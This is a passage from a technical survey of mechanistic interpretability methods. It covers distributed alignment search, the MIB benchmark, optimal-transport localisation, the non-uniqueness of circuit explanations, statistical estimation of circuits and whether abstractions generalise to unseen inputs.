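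Some of the scores need a baseline. In the RAVEL questions, half of the swaps should change the answer and half should leave it alone, so a patch that changes every attribute, or none, is right about half the time. DAS's average of 58% for a city's country in Llama is therefore modest. Replacing the whole state scored 100% in Gemma's best layer when the variable was the letter of the answer, but any network that answers correctly would pass that test in a late enough layer.

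The carry results are the weakest, with Gemma's at chance and Llama's not much better. Gemma's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, while Llama's encodes a multi-digit number as one token, which may explain the difference. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no carry variable, or may represent it in a way that linear directions do not capture.

The indirect object identification test uses an algorithm fitted to predict, from the position and identity of the repeated name, how strongly GPT-2 small prefers the right name. The score is the average squared error of the match, so lower is better. DAS had an error of 2.20 for the position and 2.08 for the name, compared with 2.45 and 2.82 for swapping whole attention heads. Selected neurons did almost as well as DAS on the position (2.22) but not on the name (2.35).

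### Later entries and the circuit track

The benchmark accepts new entries, and a 2025 competition invited them. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that only one team entered the variable track, with two extensions of DAS. One passes the rotated coordinates through tanh, which maps numbers to between −1 and 1. The other does the same and adds a small neural network.

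| Variable, Llama 3.1 8B | DAS | With tanh | With a small network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 75 (83) | 84 (89) | 83 (89) |
| Country | 58 (64) | 70 (79) | 70 (78) |
| Language | 63 (70) | 72 (79) | 72 (79) |
| Carry | 54 (65) | 53 (65) | not entered |

The gains on RAVEL are large, but those on the multiple-choice questions were at most a few points, and the carry score did not change. Arad and colleagues warn that a very flexible map may find variables the model does not have, and they ask for further checks. The warning is less pressing here because the small network operates only during training and did no better than tanh alone, so the higher scores probably do not come from extra flexibility.

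MIB's other track compares methods for finding circuits. It tests circuits at many sizes rather than one, keeping from 0.1% of the connections up to all of them. One score is the average gap between the circuits' faithfulness and the full model's, so zero is best. On indirect object identification in Qwen 2.5 0.5B, random circuits scored 0.72, patching every connection exactly scored 0.49, and attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps scored 0.02. Attribution patching's lead is surprising because it only approximates exact patching. Mueller and colleagues point out that exact patching is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and that it measures connections one at a time, so it can misjudge the effect of removing many at once.

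The benchmark also includes information flow routes, a method that keeps a connection if the sender's output resembles the receiver's input, without making any interventions. On the same task, where lower scores are better, it scored 0.42 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.02 or 0.03 for the best methods, and it did worse than random circuits in Gemma and Llama. Because the benchmark scores circuits by intervening on them, it favours methods that search by intervention.

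The competition's best circuit entries averaged the results of several methods or discarded connections whose effect changed sign between samples. The winning entry depended on whether the score measured how closely a circuit matched the model or how well it did the task.

### Locating variables by optimal transport

*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) replaces most of the search with a matching problem, which avoids training a new DAS rotation for every candidate layer and token. It describes each variable in the algorithm, and each candidate site in the network, by how swapping it between many pairs of inputs changes the output. A variable should match the sites whose swaps have similar effects.

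Suppose one pair of inputs for hierarchical equality differs only in the left equality, and another only in the right. Swapping the left equality flips the answer on the first pair only, so its signature is (1, 0). The right equality's signature is (0, 1). Three sites in the network have signatures (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.8) and (0, 0). The mismatch between a variable and a site is the squared distance between their signatures.

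| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Site 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left equality | 0.02 | 1.45 | 1.00 |
| Right equality | 1.62 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

Optimal transport treats this like moving sand from two piles (the left and right equalities) into three holes (the sites) with the least total work. Most of the left equality's sand goes to site 1, and most of the right equality's goes to site 2. But if every hole must receive the same amount, a third of the sand has to go to site 3, which does nothing. For large networks, PLOT therefore uses a version that allows empty holes.

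PLOT then keeps the best-matching sites for each variable, tries different strengths for the swap, and selects the combination with the highest IIA on a separate set of pairs. It can choose a layer and then a part of that layer, or choose only the layer and use DAS for the rest.

| Task | Method | Average IIA | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical equality, small network | PLOT | 99.3% | 4 seconds |
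| Hierarchical equality, small network | DAS | 99.7% | 184 seconds |
| Adding 4-bit numbers, small recurrent network | PLOT, two stages | 93.6% | 20 seconds |
| Adding 4-bit numbers, small recurrent network | DAS where PLOT points | 99.1% | 15 seconds |
| Adding 4-bit numbers, small recurrent network | DAS everywhere | 99.1% | 55 seconds |
| MIB colour questions, Gemma 2 2B | PLOT, two stages | 86.1% | 68 minutes |
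| MIB colour questions, Gemma 2 2B | Mask on principal components | 85.7% | 15 minutes |
| MIB colour questions, Gemma 2 2B | DAS where PLOT points | 87.5% | 25 minutes |
| MIB colour questions, Gemma 2 2B | DAS in every layer | 89.6% | 510 minutes |

The PLOT rows for addition and the colour questions use principal components, which worked better than neurons. PLOT is most useful as a guide for DAS, since it cut the running time on Gemma by a factor of 20 and lowered accuracy by about two points. On its own, PLOT was no more accurate on Gemma than a mask on principal components and took over four times as long.

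The Gemma averages combine two variables, and each method did better on one of them. DAS scored 92.2% on the position of the right option, against 76.4% for PLOT, while PLOT scored 95.8% on the letter of the answer, against 87.0% for DAS.

The recurrent network learned to add perfectly, and DAS found its carries almost perfectly. DAS can therefore find a carry that a network represents in a simple way, so the failure to find one in Llama is weak evidence that Llama does not represent a carry like that. The evidence is only weak because the two networks differ so much in size and training.

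On the hierarchical equality task, PLOT reached 99.3% by selecting individual neurons, without any rotation. In the first DAS experiments, the best groups of neighbouring neurons scored only about 60%. PLOT has more freedom because it can combine neurons from anywhere in the network and weight them differently. The gap may also reflect differences between the networks, which were trained separately.

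PLOT can adjust the strength of a swap, which can put the network in a state that no input produces. For example, if the search selects one neuron and a strength of 4, the patch moves that neuron four times as far as the source input would. This resembles steering more than an exchange of values. Chang and colleagues call the result a "handle" on the network, and say that a high IIA supports a match on the tested pairs but does not establish an exact abstraction.

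## Several explanations for the same network

The methods described so far score one explanation at a time. A high score rules out many alternatives, but a different explanation might score just as high, and a researcher who stops at the first high-scoring one would not discover it. Statisticians call this a question of identifiability, and since 2025 several groups have asked whether explanations of neural networks are identifiable.

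### What identifiability means

Suppose we weigh two parcels together and the scale shows 5 kg. The parcels may weigh 2 and 3 kg, or 1 and 4. Weighing the pair a thousand times would give a more precise total, but not the weight of each parcel. To find that, we can weigh one parcel alone and subtract its weight from the total.

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions, with one distribution P_θ for each possible value of an unknown θ. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, give the standard definition. The model is identifiable if different values of θ always produce different data:

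if θ ≠ θ′, then P_θ ≠ P_θ′

The weights (2, 3) and (1, 4) violate this condition because they predict the same readings. For a neural network, θ is the explanation and the data are the results of the experiments. The explanation is identifiable if the experiments and criteria in use rule out all but one candidate.

Experiments can fail to single out one explanation of a network for two reasons. They may be too weak to distinguish between the candidates, or the network may contain several mechanisms that are each enough to produce the behaviour. More data of the same kind doesn't help in either case.

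### Two ways to compute XOR

XOR ("exclusive or") is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. We can compute it as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". The two formulas always give the same answer but go through different intermediate steps. An invented network with four middle neurons does both:

h1 = ReLU(A − B)

h2 = ReLU(B − A)

h3 = A + B

h4 = ReLU(A + B − 1)

output = h1 + h2 + h3 − 2·h4, with the answer "true" if the output is above 0.5

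| A, B | h1 | h2 | h3 | h4 | Output | Output from h1 and h2 alone | Output from h3 and h4 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The neuron h1 records "A without B", and h2 records "B without A". The neuron h3 is above zero when A or B is true, and h4 is above zero only when both are. Either pair alone gives the correct output for all four inputs. A researcher looking for a small circuit that reproduces the behaviour could therefore report either pair, each with a perfect score, and the two reports would describe different algorithms.

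A single circuit can also have several interpretations. Suppose we keep only h3 and h4, and interpret them as "A or B" and "A and B". The output rule could be "the first but not the second" or "exactly one of the two". These rules differ only when "A or B" is false and "A and B" is true. No input produces this combination, so we can't distinguish the rules by running the circuit without intervening. We can produce it with an interchange intervention, using (1, 1) as the base and inserting the value of h3 from (0, 0). The output is then 0 − 2 = −2, so the answer is "false". This matches the first rule, while the second would give "true".

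### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained miniature networks on Boolean functions such as XOR. The networks were small enough for a computer to try every candidate explanation, so the researchers could count how many pass the field's own tests. They applied two strategies:

- Where-then-what: find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour, then interpret it by assigning a logic gate to each neuron. The tests are how often the circuit's answer is wrong, and whether the activations consistently match the values the gates should have.
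- What-then-where: start from a candidate algorithm, then search for the neurons that carry its variables. The test is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA).

For a network trained on XOR, neither strategy gave a unique result at either stage.

| Strategy | What might be unique | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| Where-then-what | the circuit | 85 circuits with no errors |
| Where-then-what | the interpretation of a circuit | 535.8 per circuit on average |
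| What-then-where | the algorithm | more than one algorithm fitted |
| What-then-where | the place where an algorithm sits | 159 perfect minimal mappings from two candidate algorithms |

Multiplying the first two rows gives about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation for a network that computes one logical operation. In the last row, a minimal mapping uses no more of the network than it needs. Since the 159 mappings are split between two algorithms, at least one algorithm must have 80 or more possible locations.

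XOR has only four inputs, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail, but Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in a network that reads handwritten digits. In their experiments, the number of explanations grew with the size of the network, and longer training, noisy training data and training on several functions at once did not remove the problem.

The explanations are still not arbitrary, since most conceivable circuits and gate assignments fail the tests, and some of the survivors may differ only in detail. But the tests do not justify calling any one circuit in such a network "the circuit for XOR", and larger models have far more candidates than anyone can enumerate.

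### Larger networks

Part of the question is whether networks that behave identically work identically. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time, to report whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then used interchange interventions to measure how many of each network's six hidden units carry the answer. After a network had read three bits, they replaced the values of a chosen set of units with the values from a run on three other bits, and the network then read three more. The intervention succeeded if the network gave the right answer for those other three bits followed by the last three.

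They did this for every set of units and all 512 combinations of bits. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

They repeated the exercise for indirect object identification with GPT-2 small and five models that share its architecture and differ from one another only in their random training seed. GPT-2 small needed three attention heads and the other five models needed two each, although all six were at least 98.9% accurate.

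The size of a smallest circuit depends on the threshold, though, so a difference of one unit can reflect only a small change. In one recurrent network, the smallest circuit shrank from four units to three between two stages of training because the best set of three had just crossed the 90% threshold. Accuracy was 100% just before and just after.

In each of the five seed models, exactly one of all the possible pairs of heads passed the 90% test. So a narrow enough question, here which two heads carry the answer at the last token, can have a single answer. This result doesn't establish what those heads compute or how the information reached them.

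*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched for whole subgraphs and reported two that solve indirect object identification perfectly and meet the usual quality criteria, yet share only 4.1% of their combined parts. It calls the assumption that a function has one privileged mechanism the "Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis", and traces that assumption to the way researchers define circuit discovery, as a search for "the" responsible subgraph.

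### Alternatives within one group of neurons

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested whether a circuit is unique within a group of neurons whose effect is already known. The test began with a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire, in which a language model was asked who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The model answered "Scar", but with 18 neurons removed it answered "Simba", an intermediate step in working out the answer.

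Yavuz wrote 20 riddles of this kind and tested them on three smaller models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. For each riddle that a model could solve, he selected 12 neurons and patched in their values from the simpler question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). This switched the model's preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while patching 12 random neurons never did. He then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

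The full group was rarely necessary. For the Lion King riddle, the smallest subset that switched the preference had four, seven or eight neurons, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it. This was much more frequent when the model was unsure, meaning that the score of the right answer was less than 4 points above that of the intermediate one:

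| Model's original margin | Cases | Cases with non-overlapping alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 or more | 13 | 4 |

Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results and calls the analysis exploratory. A simple example shows why one would expect the pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5. If the margin is 2, any five neurons are enough to make it negative, so the group contains two separate sets of five. If the margin is 4, nine are needed, and any two sets of nine must share at least six neurons.

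The measured effects did roughly add up in this way, so the alternatives are better described as different portions of one pooled effect than as rival mechanisms. They still undermine the claim that a particular set of neurons is "the" cause of the answer. Neurons outside the selected 12 could also provide alternatives that this test would miss.

### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Two circuits with different connections may do the same thing. Bayat Makou and colleagues investigated this with a copying task, in which a model is given "A B C D … A B C" and should continue with D. They grouped tokens into four bands by their frequency in the training data, added a mixed control group, and extracted three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models, 75 in total.

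The circuits for rare and common tokens looked different, and those for rare tokens were systematically larger. But connections found only with one frequency band also improved performance on the others, and in every model except the smallest, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping activations between bands did not hurt performance. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits, so the researchers suggest that each search draws one sample from a class of interchangeable subgraphs. They use "phantom specialization" for the misleading appearance that the model copies rare words by a special route.

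Small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, provided a check that the tests could detect a real difference. In these models, the circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function. The tests work on connections between whole components, so they could miss a specialisation inside a component or at particular token positions.

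Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reaches a less comforting conclusion about indirect object identification in GPT-2 small. He varied seven choices an analyst has to make, such as the search objective, ablation method and evaluation metric, using only options from published tools. He then turned each circuit into a short standard statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, for example that the behaviour depends on a few connections in the late layers.

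Of 15,840 combinations of choices, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two combinations picked at random led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1%) attributed the behaviour to many connections in the early layers, and the next (28.5%) to a few in the late layers. Fixing the most influential choice, the metric, only lowered this rate of disagreement to 59.4%. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored what the statements said about size, the statements still differed on the layers for 27.1% of pairs.

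Mahale also argues that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable. He used Cohen's kappa to measure whether they succeed and fail on the same sentences, and found a value of 0.015, where 0 means two circuits agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 means they always agree.

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A third of the circuits contain only ten connections, and their accuracy ranged from 51% to 95% depending on size. Circuits that barely do the task are not evidence about whether the mechanism for it is unique. Two circuits that are each right 95% of the time agree on about 90% of sentences even when their errors are unrelated, so a low kappa between them means only that they make their few errors on different sentences.

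The reported statements are unstable whether or not this argument holds. A reader who finds "early layers" in one report and "late layers" in another has a problem even if both circuits belong to the same mechanism. Mahale studied one model and one task, and the circuits were more stable than random circuits of the same size.

### Tighter criteria

One response is to require explanations to pass stricter tests, and the invented XOR network shows that this can work. The circuit made of h1 and h2 reproduces the behaviour but fails the completeness test, because the full network still works without those two neurons. Only the circuit with all four neurons passes, and the correct description is that the network computes XOR twice, in two ways.

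Yavuz reports that setting 12 selected neurons to zero in a model with 0.6 billion parameters lowered the margin on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The result held for rephrased and new questions. But replacing the neurons' values with those from other capital questions changed almost nothing, since their activations were nearly constant. These neurons affect the answer, but there is no evidence that they carry information about a particular country. The random-neuron control alone would not have shown this.

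Stability is another possible requirement. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that replacing a few examples with equivalent ones can yield a substantially different circuit, and it proposes guarantees that a circuit will survive such changes.

Méloux and colleagues suggest using stronger constraints from causal abstraction and applying several criteria at once. Causal abstraction is not enough by itself, because 159 mappings in their XOR network passed its test. Their search also covered only a finite list of candidates. If alignment maps can be arbitrarily complex, almost any algorithm that gives the right answers fits the network, as Sutter and colleagues proved.

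### Accepting several explanations

Another response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Several valid theories coexist in some sciences, and Méloux and colleagues argue that prediction and control may not require a single explanation, although understanding probably does. For example, a doctor can use either of two models of a disease if both predict the same response to every available treatment.

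Several explanations for the same network are harmless only if they agree about the interventions that someone intends to make, which is a demanding condition. In the XOR network, both two-neuron circuits predict the answers perfectly, but an engineer who tried to disable XOR by removing the two neurons in either circuit would find the network working as before.

A more ambitious approach is to define when two explanations count as the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the two XOR formulas are different. A network with only h1 and h2 implements "A without B, or B without A". It cannot implement "A or B, but not both" in that layer, because the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the same activations, while "A or B" is false for (0, 0) and true for (1, 1). Swapping the order of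 a formula's two halves, by contrast, does not change which networks implement it.

If this works, researchers could report an equivalence class instead of arguing about its members. Sun and Toneva note, however, that an interpretation always depends on a chosen level of detail, and that attempts to define equivalence without one give pathological results. Because nobody can list every implementation, their congruity score compares the activations of sampled variants.

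They also used the score to compare tasks, asking whether GPT-2's prediction of certain tokens resembles its identification of parts of speech, a mostly grammatical skill. Predicting tokens in general had a congruity of 0.48 with identifying parts of speech. Closing brackets and sentence-ending punctuation scored significantly higher, as expected if the model predicts them mainly from grammar. Articles and prepositions were no different from tokens in general. A shared mechanism could explain such similarity, but the score alone does not show what the mechanism is.

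### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests.

Interpretability research has produced similar results. One study recorded the activations of a BERT model with random weights on 300 sentences from film reviews, and found several directions that correlated with whether a review was positive. A simple probe also predicted this better than chance. The study reports that sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and causal abstraction have also given plausible explanations of random networks.

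As a basic remedy, they run the same method on a randomised copy of the network and check whether the trained one gives a significantly stronger result. For probes, this removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the size of the others. They consider this test a very low bar, because a trained network can differ from a random one in many ways unrelated to the proposed explanation.

The larger proposal treats an explanation as a simplified model for answering causal questions about the network, with parameters that the researcher estimates from experiments. These estimates have margins of error, and the reported margin should be wide when a method produces very different explanations from slightly different data. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) applies this idea to circuits. A circuit search estimates the importance of every connection from a sample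 of prompts and keeps those that pass some rule, so the resulting circuit depends on the sample and the rule as well as on the network. Researchers seldom report how much the circuit would vary if the sample or rule changed.

He and colleagues show that the usual practice of measuring every candidate set of heads and reporting that one of them passed can often give the wrong verdict. When the best set falls half a percentage point short of the required success rate, this practice is wrong 38% of the time with 100 test prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000, partly because the luckiest of many candidates tends to look better than it is. Their own test controls this error and certified 220 of 223 claims about circuits in seven language models, using between 32 and about 45,000 interventions per claim.

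One good example can show that a small set of heads is enough, but showing that no smaller set would do requires evidence against every smaller set. Ruling out all pairs of heads took between 100,000 and 300,000 interventions.

Margins of error do not solve the identification problem. Weighing several parcels together more times reduces the uncertainty about their total weight, but not about how that weight is divided among them. The statistical approach is useful because it requires researchers to separate these two kinds of uncertainty and to name the alternatives that their experiment could have ruled out.

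### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want to make that separation a publishing norm. They take the model from economics, where a paper that claims a causal effect states the assumptions under which its data reveal one. They ask authors to do five things:

1. State in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim.
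2. Name the strategy that supports the claim.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each.
4. Test each core assumption, show how the conclusions change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

For the indirect-object circuit, the assumptions would include that the circuit contains every pathway for the task, that patching does not activate a dormant pathway, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. For distributed alignment search, they would include that the optimiser found an existing alignment rather than creating one. Lin and Liu's slogan is "Validation is not identification." A good score for faithfulness or IIA shows that an explanation fits, but concluding that the mechanism it describes is the cause also requires these assumptions.

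Lin and Liu support the proposal with an audit of ten well-known papers. None had a section on identification assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five treated a validation score as causal support, three did so in part, and two kept validation and causal support separate. They chose the papers deliberately and one person did the coding, so the audit gives examples but does not estimate how common these practices are.

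Their audit of 30 papers is weaker. Two people coded the papers from titles, abstracts and basic details. They again found no dedicated section, but an abstract is unlikely to contain one. The researchers counted either 19 or 26 papers that substitute validation for identification, depending on how they settled disagreements. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions (kappa 0.26).

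Some people see interpretability as engineering, and Lin and Liu reply that the norm applies only to papers that use causal language. Others worry that it is too early for formal requirements. Lin and Liu reply that authors may use any causal framework or none, provided they state what their own interventions assume. They concede that the lists of assumptions could become boilerplate, and ask reviewers to look for assumptions that a result could contradict.

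Disclosure would have required a researcher who reported one of the XOR network's 85 circuits to state that the network has no others, and anyone with the network could then have checked that claim. The number of explanations would have stayed the same.

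## Whether an abstraction holds on untested inputs

An explanation can pass every test on a set of inputs and still be wrong about the network, because the inputs are too alike to expose the mistake. Take a network with two inputs, X1 and X2, each 0 or 1, and three further variables:

X3 = X1

X4 = X2

X5 = X3

X1 determines the output, X5, and X2 has no effect on it. The candidate algorithm is a chain, Y1 → Y2 → Y3, in which each variable copies the one before. It would describe the network well if Y1 corresponded to X1. Suppose a researcher instead pairs Y1 with X2, Y2 with X3 and Y3 with X5, and tests only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1).

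| Input | Intervention | Network: X2, X3, X5 | Algorithm: Y1, Y2, Y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | none | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| (0, 0) | X3 and Y2 set to 1 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | none | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| (1, 1) | X3 and Y2 set to 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| (1, 0) | none | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |

On the two tested inputs the match is perfect. On (1, 0) the algorithm predicts 0 and the network outputs 1.

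### A failure of generalisation or of explanation?

Testing an abstraction on some inputs cannot show whether it holds on the rest, however many we test. For any n, a network could receive each input's index along with the input, ignore the index up to n, and add 1 to its result on every later input. The abstraction would pass every test on the first n inputs and fail on input n + 1. Only an assumption about the network can rule this out.

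The algorithm also credits the output to X2, which is false of the network even on (0, 0), one of the two original inputs. On Woodward's account, X2 causes the output only if changing X2 alone could change the output, but setting X2 to 1 in a run on (0, 0) leaves the output at 0. Beckers and Halpern's strong abstraction rules this out because it requires setting Y1 to 1 to have a counterpart in the network, and the counterpart fails. However, setting X2 to 1 in a run on (0, 0) is the same as running the input (0, 1), so this test also goes beyond the two original inputs.

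One response is to attach a condition to the abstraction, here "valid when X1 = X2". Networks often learn rules that work on nearly all the inputs they receive but fail on deliberately constructed ones, and an explanation of the typical case is still useful. Li and colleagues write such a condition for a real network by training a classifier to recognise well-explained inputs. With the condition attached, every prediction about the output is correct. But the algorithm still uses the wrong input, so an engineer who disconnected X2 to disable the behaviour would achieve nothing. The condition is therefore enough for predicting answers on familiar inputs, but not for finding out what the network uses.

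### Three ways to go beyond the tests

Researchers can extend a tested abstraction in three directions, and each needs different support:

- New inputs of the same kind: Asiaee's statistical bounds cover these, provided that the new inputs come from the distribution that supplied the tests.
- New kinds of input, such as another language or a longer text: the bounds say nothing here, because the distribution has changed.
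- New interventions, such as larger changes or swaps of more components at once: a high score under mild changes is no guarantee here, as Asiaee's digit networks showed.

The network with X1 and X2 fails on a new kind of input. A thousand random draws from (0, 0) and (1, 1) would all succeed, and the resulting bound would be tight and correct for those inputs but would not apply to (1, 0).

### Simplified networks outside their training data

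An early experiment with small transformers shows how large the difference can be. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) used strings of nested brackets such as ([]){}, with 20 types of bracket and up to ten levels of nesting in training. Transformers with two layers and one attention head per layer had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions from their partners. The networks learned something close to an existing hand-written algorithm for transformers. The first layer computes each position's nesting depth, and the head in the second layer uses the depth to find the most recent unmatched bracket.

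The researchers then simplified the second head. In one version they kept only the few directions along which its queries and keys vary most, computed from 1,000 training strings. In another they made the head put all its attention on the position with the highest score.

| Test strings | Original network | Only four directions kept | All attention on one position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns of opening and closing seen in training, with other bracket types | perfect | almost always the same answers | faithful |
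| New patterns | almost perfect | many different answers | faithful |
| Deeper nesting than in training | about 75% correct | many different answers | slightly more accurate than the original |

Keeping four directions makes the network appear to generalise worse than it does, while concentrating the attention makes it appear to generalise better. A researcher therefore cannot correct for both errors by always assuming worse generalisation. The reduced heads seem to keep coarse information, such as whether the depth is odd or even, but lose the finer distinctions that the original relies on for unfamiliar strings.

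Larger networks trained to predict the next character of Java code showed a similar gap. Friedman and colleagues simplified one head at a time, and agreement with the original network was higher on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go. When the network had to repeat a word from earlier in the code, simplifying one head that behaved like an induction head lowered agreement to 75% on Java and to as little as 61% on the other languages. Java with deeper nesting showed no visible gap, possibly because real code contains other clues to which bracket comes next.

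These simplified networks are reduced copies, not algorithms with intelligible variables, and the researchers simplified only one component at a time. The lesson still applies to distributed alignment search (DAS), which also learns its directions from a sample of inputs. Fitting a simplification on a wider range of inputs might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a network can represent a feature weakly even when generalisation depends on it. A method that keeps only the strongest directions would then lose that feature.

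### Using an abstraction to predict errors

If a network gets its answers right by computing certain variables, we might expect it to go wrong when it fails to compute them. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, using Llama 3 8B on five tasks, including indirect object identification, the price task from the Alpaca study and multiple-choice exam questions. For each task, they changed the inputs in two ways that should not matter but lowered the model's accuracy.

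Their main method, counterfactual simulation, goes like this:

1. On ordinary inputs that the model answers correctly, use DAS to find the subspace that carries a high-level variable.
2. Run the model on a new input and record its answer and the contents of that subspace.
3. Insert those contents into runs on several of the ordinary inputs.
4. Count how often the model gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. A low count suggests that the answer to the new input is wrong.

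For example, suppose the model reads a sentence with two unfamiliar names and answers with the first one. If it reached this answer in the usual way, its subspace should encode "first name". Copying the subspace's contents into the model's run on an ordinary sentence about Juana and Kristi should then make it answer "Juana". If it doesn't, something other than the usual mechanism probably produced the original answer.

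The researchers compared this with the model's own confidence and with a probe trained on examples of right and wrong answers. The table shows the probability that each method ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one, so 0.5 is chance. For confidence and simulation, it shows the best-scoring variant.

| Task and change | Model's accuracy before and after | Confidence | Probe on the last token of the prompt | Counterfactual simulation |
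|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, other currency format | 96% → 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.856 |
| Indirect object, names from another language | 98% → 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.997 |
| Facts about entities, other worked examples in the prompt | 90% → 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.931 |
| Exam questions, with a distracting addition | 65% → 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.810 |
| Following an instruction, reworded | 97% → 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.772 |

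Simulation did best in eight of the ten changed settings and beat earlier methods by 13.84% on average. The price task shows why the choice of features matters. On ordinary prompts the probe scored 0.955 and simulation 0.907, but with a new currency format the probe's score fell by a third, while simulation's fell by about five points.

This is the best evidence so far that a variable located on familiar inputs can still be informative on unfamiliar ones. It does not show that the whole abstraction generalises, because the unfamiliar input is always the source of the swap and never the base. The experiment therefore tests what the model stored while reading the new input, not whether the later layers would still use the variable correctly in that setting. The method also needs a good algorithm for the task. For the exam questions, the researchers knew only that the task is multiple choice,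 and on ordinary questions confidence did slightly better than the method (0.810 against 0.785).

Across candidate locations, error prediction improved as interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) rose, until IIA approached 100%. Some locations in early layers had a high IIA but predicted errors poorly, probably because the model computes the variable there whether or not it goes on to answer correctly. Huang and colleagues suggest using error prediction to choose between locations with similar IIA.

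### Circuits that change with the examples

Even on a single kind of input, the explanation can depend on which examples researchers happen to collect. *Certified Circuits* addresses this by running a circuit search many times on random subsets of the data. In the image experiments, each example has a 60% chance of being dropped from a run. After 1,000 runs, the method keeps a component if there is enough statistical confidence that more than 95% of such runs would select it, and excludes it if there is enough confidence that more than 95% would leave it out. Otherwise the method abstains, which also leaves the component out of the circuit.

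The guarantee follows from a short argument. If someone replaces one example, 60% of the runs would have dropped it anyway and give the same result. The replacement can therefore affect at most 40% of runs, so a component that more than 95% of runs selected will still appear in more than 55%. In general, with deletion probability p and threshold τ, the majority decision survives r replacements, insertions or deletions if

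p^r ≥ 1.5 − τ

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, this holds for r = 1 but not for r = 2, because 0.36 is less than 0.55. Protection against five changes would require dropping about 89% of the examples in each run, which is practical only with a large dataset. The argument guarantees only that the component keeps its majority, so repeating the procedure on the edited data could end in abstention.

The smaller circuits also did better on unfamiliar images. The researchers searched ResNet-101, a network that classifies photographs, for the circuit of each of 100 image classes, and switched off the rest of the network.

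| Images | Whole network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in the search | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The test of a crocodile circuit uses only pictures of crocodiles, so a circuit that always answered "crocodile" would score 100%. A faithful account of the network should also reproduce its mistakes. If the whole network is right on 7% of a set of images and a circuit scores 94% on the same images, the circuit has isolated evidence for the class but does not explain what the network does with those images.

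More relevantly, when the search was repeated on the unfamiliar images, the certified circuits from the two searches generally shared more of their components than the ordinary circuits did. The exception was ImageNet-O, where the overlap varied widely between classes for both methods.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) that many explanations fail on new inputs because the original claim was stronger than its evidence. They build on Judea Pearl's three-level hierarchy of causal questions: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if we change something) and counterfactuals (what would have happened in this particular case). According to *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), answering a question at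 one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

Joshi and colleagues apply this to a model that refuses harmful requests:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
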